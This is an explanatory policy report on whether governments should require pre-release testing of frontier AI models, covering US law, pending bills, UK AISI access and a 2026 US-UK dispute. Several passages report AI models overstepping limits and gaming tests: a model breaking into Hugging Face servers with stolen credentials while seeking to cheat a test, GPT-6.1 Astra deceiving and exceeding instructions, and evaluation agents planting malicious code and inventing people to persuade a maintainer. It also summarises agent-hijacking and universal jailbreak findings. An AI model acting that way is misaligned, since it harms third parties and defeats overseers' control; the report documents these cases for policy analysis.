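
#### Authority from Congress

A president can't create a general licensing requirement for AI models without Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. An agency that relied on an old statute to license AI models would probably fail that test.

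Supporters of quick action reply that Congress has given the executive wide powers over exports and defence production. Those powers may justify an order about one model or one group of customers, though even that is in doubt after June. A permanent licence for every frontier model would require a much broader reading of them. A new statute would solve most of the problem, since Congress can regulate interstate commerce. It would still have to give the regulator an "intelligible principle", but the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935.

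#### Free speech

The First Amendment is a harder obstacle because American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or government bans on speech before it is published. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Developers could argue that a model's weights or its answers are speech, and that a licence to release the model is therefore a licence to publish.

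Developers who challenged a testing requirement as a prior restraint on speech would have some precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a developer's lawyers would certainly cite it.

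The main reply to the First Amendment objection is that the government would be regulating what a model does. A program that breaks into a power station is a tool, and the government licenses many dangerous tools. Courts apply a more lenient test when a law targets conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. They also tend to defer to the government on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

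This reply is strong for a test of whether a model can hack a network without help, but weaker for a test of whether it explains how to grow a virus, because the harm then comes from what the words convey. The reply is also weaker when a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to study, because that company looks more like a publisher than one that sells access to a service.

A statute could improve its chances in court by copying the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period whether to grant the licence or go to court and prove its case. FRONTIER's emergency orders partly meet this standard, since they expire and the Secretary has to justify them, but the developer must ask for the hearing. A licensing law that required tests only for a few severe capabilities, with a short deadline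 and quick access to a judge, would have a fair chance of surviving, but one that let the regulator refuse any model it thought harmful would probably not survive.

#### Procedure that may be too slow

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect. Companies can then sue. This process often takes more than a year, during which a developer may release several generations of models, so the tests in the rule may be outdated.

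Congress can shorten the rulemaking process. The July FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write its first rules, though agencies rarely face much consequence for missing a statutory deadline. An agency may also skip the comment period when it has good cause, such as an emergency, and it can issue an order to a single company without making a general rule. The better solution is probably to put the duty to test in the statute and leave the particular tests to guidance, which the agency can change quickly. But guidance doesn't bind developers the way a rule does, and an agency that treats it as binding risks a lawsuit.

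The same law protects developers by generally requiring an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the licence, except for wilful violations or where public health or safety requires otherwise. A regulator would often invoke the safety exception in this field, so developers would want Congress to define it narrowly.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They will lose little progress, because few bills had advanced far. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

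The new majority is sympathetic to such bills. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, has published six principles for legislation on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A coalition of outside groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to senators in September that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

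To become law, a bill needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The sponsors therefore need support from many Republicans, and only one supports SAFE.

The dispute over state law is likely to decide whether Congress requires testing before release. When Obernolte introduced the July bill, he wanted a "uniform national standard", according to his office's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, and the bill would have displaced the main duties in California's and New York's laws. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place, while Trump has asked Congress for a statute that overrides them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a possible compromise in September.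 Their draft would override state laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a federal power to block unsafe models. The September coalition opposes replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones, but that blocking power would be stronger than anything California or New York now has.

Trump's position is harder to predict. A statute would give his officials firmer authority over releases but would also subject them to deadlines and judicial review, and the administration may prefer the freedom it has now. Audits, incident reports and a limited emergency power therefore seem the provisions most likely to pass before 2029, perhaps as part of a defence bill that Congress has to pass anyway. A general licensing requirement would probably pass only after another serious accident or under another president.

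### Britain's promised bill

The British government first promised a law on frontier models before most of the American bills were introduced. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. By the middle of 2025 the government had postponed the bill in favour of a broader one.

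In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has since indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Burnham hopes to win support for those principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement could make it easier to align British rules with those of other countries. But such negotiations often overrun, and AISI would still depend on goodwill while they continued.

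Parliament could give AISI a right of access without creating a licensing system. A short bill could let the institute require a developer to supply a model, including a version without safeguards, a fixed number of days before its British release. The bill could set a fine for refusal and leave the decision to release with the company. British law has a precedent in the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from online services and fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

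The legal obstacles to such bills are smaller in Britain than in the United States. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, and no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Judges can declare an Act incompatible with the right to free expression in the Human Rights Act, but that right allows proportionate limits for national security and public safety.

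The practical obstacles are larger, because most frontier developers are American. A company could respond to a British access law by releasing its models in Britain later or not at all. The law might also require it to hand over a model that the White House was asking it to withhold. The White House made such a request in the autumn of 2026, when Britain had no such law. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find an access law harder to avoid than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

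Legal powers might also make developers less open with AISI. They now share unfinished work with its researchers, who can't punish them, but they may send more lawyers and fewer engineers to meetings with a regulator. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to another body, such as Ofcom, and leaving AISI to do the testing. AISI's researchers could then keep working with developers informally, and the legal power would matter mainly when a developer refused access.

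## The case for and against making testing compulsory

The debate is mainly about whether a developer should be able to refuse testing. Few people think governments should have no role in overseeing frontier models. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues against any power to approve releases but wants CAISI to keep testing models before release.

The case for compulsion has three premises:

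1. Dangerous models can harm people who had no say in their release.
2. Government testers find some dangers that developers miss.
3. Voluntary access fails when commercial or political pressure is greatest.

If developers always took part, voluntary testing could protect outsiders and catch missed dangers as well as a law could. The case for compulsory testing therefore depends most on how developers behave under pressure.

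### Harm to people who had no say

A customer who buys a model accepts some risk, but the victim of a cyberattack does not. One example is the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, a model searched for secret information that would let it cheat on the test. Although nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face, it used stolen credentials and zero-day vulnerabilities to find a way to run code on the company's servers.

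This supports the premise but is a poor argument for testing just before release. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now tests alignment and monitors behaviour when its own staff use a model. No federal law requires this. A law aimed at such accidents would have to cover internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would.

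An opponent of compulsory testing could accept the premise and still prefer liability, since developers have a reason to be careful if victims can sue. Liability works fairly well for a break-in with a known victim and a rich defendant, but badly for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, because the company can't pay more than it has.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue for acting before a disaster happens. Governments usually act afterwards, as the United States did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher think this could be too late for AI. Whether it would be depends on how bad the first serious accident is, which nobody knows, though the accidents of 2026 were much less serious than an air disaster.

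### What government testers have found

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In July 2025 CAISI worked with the company on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

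CAISI had early access to the product but attacked it after its release. AISI's work with OpenAI is better evidence for testing before release. From May 2025, AISI tried to break the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released that July, and GPT-5, released in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, enforcement changes and more training for its classifiers. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI does not say how many of the fixes came before the releases.

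AISI later found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. AISI's experts took six hours to develop it, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI made a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the patch.

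These cases strongly support the premise, though a good private laboratory might have found the flaws too. Access was voluntary in every case, so they are evidence for testing but little evidence on whether it should be compulsory.

A test can also come too late to affect a release. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had launched the model earlier that month. If a law had guaranteed access by a fixed date, AISI might have reached the finding sooner, unless it needed the time anyway.

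### Promises under pressure

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from eight of the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

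A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a company that kept it privately could also score zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places with at least 60% each. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't verify the commitments than that frontier developers ignore them.

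Late or missing safety reports are more direct evidence. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. California's SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release for models above its threshold, which deals with part of this problem. Vague safety frameworks remain a weakness, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new legislation increasingly relies on them to hold companies to account.

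Competition also puts developers under pressure. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. This is understandable, since a cautious company can't protect anyone if it loses its customers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August. Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

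Political pressure can also end voluntary access, as it did that autumn when Britain lost early access to new American models. A British access law might not have prevented this.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence for trusting developers is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The two findings may be related, as Jain said that the model had become more persistent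 in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

No law required these tests, and no official is known to have ordered OpenAI to act on them. OpenAI gave up an important product because of what its own staff found, which is evidence against the view that developers will always put revenue first.

But the circumstances made caution easier than usual. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a strong model to sell without the upgrade. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company had also just paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day, and a bad release that week would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI released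 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the upgrade by only weeks.

The public record of companies' decisions is also selective. The public hears when a company cancels a release, because the company can take credit for it. If another developer saw similar results and released its model anyway, the public might never find out. We can therefore infer little from one good decision about how often companies make bad ones. Compulsory disclosure or access would help to establish this, even if officials had no power to stop a release.

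### Objections to compulsion

#### The tests aren't good enough

A poor test can block many safe models. Suppose that 2 in every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones would fail, so about 86% of the failures would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, and part of the objection to compulsory testing is that nobody knows the real ones.

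Testing can also cause harm. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In an incident with OpenAI models, the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, according to OpenAI. The private testing company Irregular also reported an incident the next day. Requiring more tests would create more opportunities for such accidents unless testers improved their security first.

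The objection that testing methods are immature is strong against requiring models to pass a test, but much weaker against requiring developers to give testers access. If the developer still decides whether to release the model, a false alarm leads to some meetings and perhaps an extra week of work. Immature methods are also a reason to let testers see more models, because the methods are unlikely to improve without practice. Opponents of compulsory testing who support voluntary testing rely on the same imperfect methods.

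#### Governments don't have the staff

Developers can test on a scale that few agencies approach. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began.

The computing is the easier part to fix. At an assumed $2 an hour, that search would have cost $1.4 million, which any large government could afford. Experts are harder to find, partly because developers pay them so well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on developers for money.

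A shortage of staff delays releases under a law that requires approval, but only makes testing less thorough under a law that gives testers access for a fixed period.

#### Delay helps rivals

Opponents worry most about competition from Chinese developers, whose best models have open weights that anyone can download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far such models trail the leading closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released just under seven months before it. The gap was thus 4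 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research separately estimated a gap of 5.7 months. Neither figure can be used to predict how quickly open models will match the large jump AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

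A 30-day wait would equal between a seventh and a quarter of the gap AISI estimated. That fraction probably overstates how far the wait would set the country back. A developer can train its next model while officials test the current one, so its research need not slow down. Chinese developers may also learn from the answers of released American models. If so, a later release would delay them too.

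The harm to defenders may matter more. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If defenders get a model a month late and the open equivalent arrives on its original date, four months of preparation become three. A mandatory waiting period should therefore give vetted defenders early access. Executive Order 14409 does the reverse by putting the government's 30 days before the release to trusted partners.

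A domestic testing law also can't control models from abroad. One such model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Governments can still test foreign models once they have access. CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in August, although its hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests, according to NIST. A domestic law can therefore delay attackers' access to a cyber capability by months, but can't prevent it permanently.

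#### Officials can abuse the power

Loesel argues that a government able to keep a developer from earning revenue can demand concessions. An official might first ask for safeguards against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He cites China, where regulators came to withhold registration until they were satisfied with a model's ideology, turning a light filing requirement into a licence.

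The danger is real, but something similar happened in the United States without a licensing law. In June 2026, a month after Loesel published his essay, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. A licensing statute might have protected the company better.

That reply holds only if the statute is well drafted. An approval law also gives officials a chance to bargain over every model, whereas export-control orders are rare and attract attention. Dividing the power would reduce the risk. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the present framework because the Director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on mistakes. A duty to give access is harder to abuse, because officials have no approval to withhold.

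#### Companies will be less open

In 2025, OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI unusually deep access to its systems. It provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off account bans for the testers and built special configurations for them. The teams met about once a week. A law could require most of this, but it could not easily make engineers volunteer their concerns.

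Aviation shows that people can be subject to compulsory rules and still report problems candidly. American aircraft operators must report accidents. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report in time. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that reported a problem early.

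OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, and kept its older voluntary framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. This suggests that law need not replace voluntary work, though a written policy is weak evidence of what engineers tell inspectors.

### One model under three systems

Suppose an American developer settles its plan on 1 September 2026 for a model with strong hacking skills, which will take 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It wants to give the model to American banks and utilities on 1 April 2027 and to the public, including Europeans, on 1 June. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Suppose also that it faces an imaginary approval law that resembles the MONITOR Act, counts giving the model to the banks and utilities as a release, and gives the regulator 60 days to decide.

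| Date | US framework | EU AI Act | Approval law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Nothing due | Deadline for the developer to notify the Commission | Nothing due |
| 31 January 2027 | The developer may ask whether the model is covered. The NSA decides. | The developer runs its own tests. The Commission may ask for documents. | The developer applies, and a private laboratory starts testing. |
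| 2 March | Government access can begin if the developer agrees. | Testing continues. | The laboratory reports to the regulator. |
| 1 April | The partners get the model. | No release in Europe yet | Deadline for the regulator. The partners get the model only if it approves. |
| 1 June | Public release | The AI Office has the developer's report. Public release | Public release under the April approval |
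| Who can stop the release? | The developer. Commerce could try export controls. | The developer, or the Commission if it has evidence of a breach and of serious danger | The developer or the regulator |

Suppose that on 20 March a tester finds a simple jailbreak that makes the model attack hospital networks. Under the American framework, officials can warn the developer and ask it to wait, but the framework itself doesn't let them force it to. In Europe the tester probably works for the developer, which must reduce the risk or face a fine. The Commission may not know about the problem unless it has asked the right question. Under the approval law, the regulator can refuse permission on 1 April.

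If someone finds the same jailbreak on 4 June, the systems look more alike. Commerce could send the developer an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic, the Commission could seek to restrict or withdraw the model, and the regulator could start to revoke the model's approval. The approval law makes the most difference before release.

### When a developer waits alone

A simple calculation helps to explain why a developer might refuse a wait that would benefit everyone else. All the figures here are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that an untested release causes a serious incident, *q* the chance that a test prevents it, *H* the cost of the incident and *C* the cost of waiting. The wait is worth accepting when

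*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose waiting costs the developer $5 million a day, or $150 million over 30 days. If its rival doesn't wait, the developer also loses $100 million from customers who leave for good. The test has a 50% chance of preventing an incident, which would cost $50 billion in total, including $5 billion for the developer. Suppose also that if the rival skips the test, attackers could do half of the $50 billion in damage with the rival's model anyway. The table shows how large *p* must be for the wait to be worthwhile.

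| Who waits | Losses counted | Cost of waiting | Harm at stake | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own | $250 million | $5 billion | 10% |
| Both | One developer's own | $150 million | $5 billion | 6% |
| One developer | Everyone's | $250 million | $25 billion | 2% |
| Both | Everyone's, per developer | $150 million | $50 billion | 0.6% |

If the developer puts the risk at 3%, it won't wait alone, even though waiting would benefit society on balance. A rule that binds both the developer and its rival would make the delay cheaper and the protection greater, which is the economic argument for it. But at 3% neither company would choose to wait even if the other did, so a mutual promise to wait would be hard to sustain without a penalty. Higher liability would help by making the developer pay more of the $50 billion.

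If *q*, the test's chance of preventing an incident, were only 5%, every break-even figure would be ten times higher. Even if both developers waited, the wait would make sense for society only when *p* was above 6%. The figures overstate the cost to society, since customers who switch to a rival still get a model.

### Designs between voluntary testing and approval

An access law like the one Parliament could pass would require a developer to hand over its model for testing but leave the decision to release it with the developer. This fits the evidence better than a general licence does, because government testers have repeatedly found flaws but can't yet reliably certify that a model is safe. A reckless company could ignore the testers' report, so the law would also need a narrow emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

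Private auditors could do some of the testing if governments can't hire enough people. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they work in a secure environment on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. A law could make such rules compulsory and license the assessors, as the FRONTIER Act would. It could also have the regulator assign an auditor to each developer and pay for the work from a levy on the industry, so that auditors wouldn't depend on the developers they assess for business.

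Some developers might accept much of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to strengthen the public bodies that evaluate models before deployment, to support independent assessment and to enact safety and security requirements. A large company can afford such rules more easily than a small one, so its support doesn't prove that the rules are cheap.

Lawmakers could also apply stricter rules where mistakes are harder to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier or withdraw the model if it discovers a problem after release. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has publicised a bill that would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. A law could therefore require only access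 for testing for closed models, and require approval only for publishing the weights of the most dangerous models. In the United States, the approval requirement would be the part most open to a free-speech challenge.

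## What the UK and the US have done together since 2024

Britain and the United States cooperate on testing under non-binding documents. Their two institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024, tested two new models together that autumn, and kept working on the same models after both institutes changed their names. The two governments endorsed this work in a wider technology deal in September 2025, but the United States suspended the deal three months later. In September 2026, news emerged that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

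### The memorandum of April 2024

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024. According to AISI, the institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and allow expert staff to move between them. They planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, which they could run without a developer's help.

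The memorandum is not a treaty and creates no obligations in international law, so neither side had a legal remedy if the other ignored it. Developers did not sign it either, which weakened the promise to share access to models. An unreleased model belongs to the company that trained it, and neither institute could share it without that company's consent. The American institute's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI partly addressed this problem.

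### The joint tests of late 2024

The first unreleased model that the UK and US institutes tested together was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. They examined its biological and cyber capabilities, its skill at software and AI development, and its safeguards. Both institutes tried public jailbreaks, which in most cases got past the model's built-in safeguards. They published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

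In December they reported on OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem step by step before answering. This time they left out safeguards and tested the other three areas. Each institute used its own set of hacking challenges, and the results differed:

| | US institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 40, all public | 47, of which 15 were public and 32 private |
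| Solved by o1 | 45% | 36% of those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level |
| Solved by the best comparison model | 35% | 46% of those at the same level |

Of the models tested, o1 performed best at hacking in the American results, but at least one older model beat it in the British results. Both results could be right, since the challenges were different and the British percentages cover only one level of difficulty. The samples were also small. A lead of ten percentage points on 40 challenges is only four challenges, and three of the challenges that only o1 solved were about cryptography.

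The institutes had access to the same model at the same time and published together, but each ran its own tests, so the testing was joint in a limited sense. They stressed that their time and resources were limited, and that more of either could have changed their findings.

### Shared methods and parallel tests

The institutes have also worked together on testing methods, which may have been the more useful part of the partnership. In January 2025 the American institute published a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The strongest known attack in its tests worked 11% of the time against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from the two institutes then developed new attacks, the best of which worked 81% of the time. Testing with only the old attacks would have understated the success rate by a factor of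 about seven.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that evaluators in the United States and several other countries also use Inspect, AISI's free program for running tests on AI models. Sharing a program makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, but the two institutes can still differ over which tests to run, as they did with o1.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, but their technical work continued. That summer they divided the testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, with CAISI trying to hijack it and AISI attacking its biological safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public versions, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic used their findings to change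 its defences, according to eWeek.

In 2026 UK AISI was still getting models early, and it tested snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research if a company used them for that research. In August AISI and CAISI both tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. By then AISI got most of its access to American models through its own relationships with developers, so a breakdown between the two governments would not automatically have ended that access.

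### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It is another memorandum of understanding and covers nuclear energy and quantum technology as well as AI. Under its passage on testing, CAISI and AISI share a mission to promote secure AI innovation. They are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards for AI models, improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

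Much of this repeats the 2024 memorandum, with more emphasis on standards. The passage gives neither institute a right to see a model. The deal as a whole is not legally binding, and the governments agreed that it would take effect alongside progress on a separate trade agreement, which made it easy to stop. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 in a dispute over trade terms, and the two governments revived part of it in October 2026.

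The suspension seems to have done little damage to testing. While it lasted, AISI examined Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5, and both institutes worked on Kimi K3. The institutes evidently didn't need the deal to cooperate. Its revival is also weak protection against another interruption, because the deal doesn't cover what happens when one government wants a developer to withhold a model from the other.

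### The dispute over British access in 2026

#### Anthropic leaves AISI out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, so the company had used outside testers. But about a week later the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026) and Kelly (2026) both describe this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

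Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. The company was working with the US government to add "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". People familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the restriction had caused concern in the British government and at AISI. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying publicly only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

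The limit to American organisations doesn't fully explain why AISI missed out. As eWeek points out, Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, but AISI had still tested it.

Another possible reason is that the earlier test went badly. In July AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to see how well they could hack. The agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic then paused some of its outside cyber evaluations.

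AISI stopped its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, announced that the institute could resume most of its work that week, after tightening control over internet access and beginning to monitor tests as they ran. So throughout September AISI could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1, even if Anthropic had supplied the model.

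This is at best a partial explanation. The pause did not cover tests of biological capabilities or of most kinds of misbehaviour, so AISI could presumably have run those. AISI was also still testing new models. According to Jones, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, when the model came out, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability as "critical".

#### The White House's request

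A political explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

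The official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws puts those systems at risk until someone fixes the flaws. This is a good reason to give American defenders the model early, but a weaker reason for delaying AISI's access, since AISI wants the model for testing and could report flaws to the Americans. However, each extra copy or account creates another chance of a leak, and the July incident had shown that AISI's own security needed work.

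The official also gave a simpler reason, that these are American companies, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing the model. If they had, the policy was only that American agencies went first, and Anthropic's case differed only because the US review of Mythos 5.1 took longer.

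It is also unclear which models the request covered. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to these launches and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had kept from AISI within a month. By the time the story appeared, AISI could have used all three models as an ordinary customer. If the request covered them, AISI would have lost the chance to test them before release, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards, which only the developers can supply.

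#### The reversal

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

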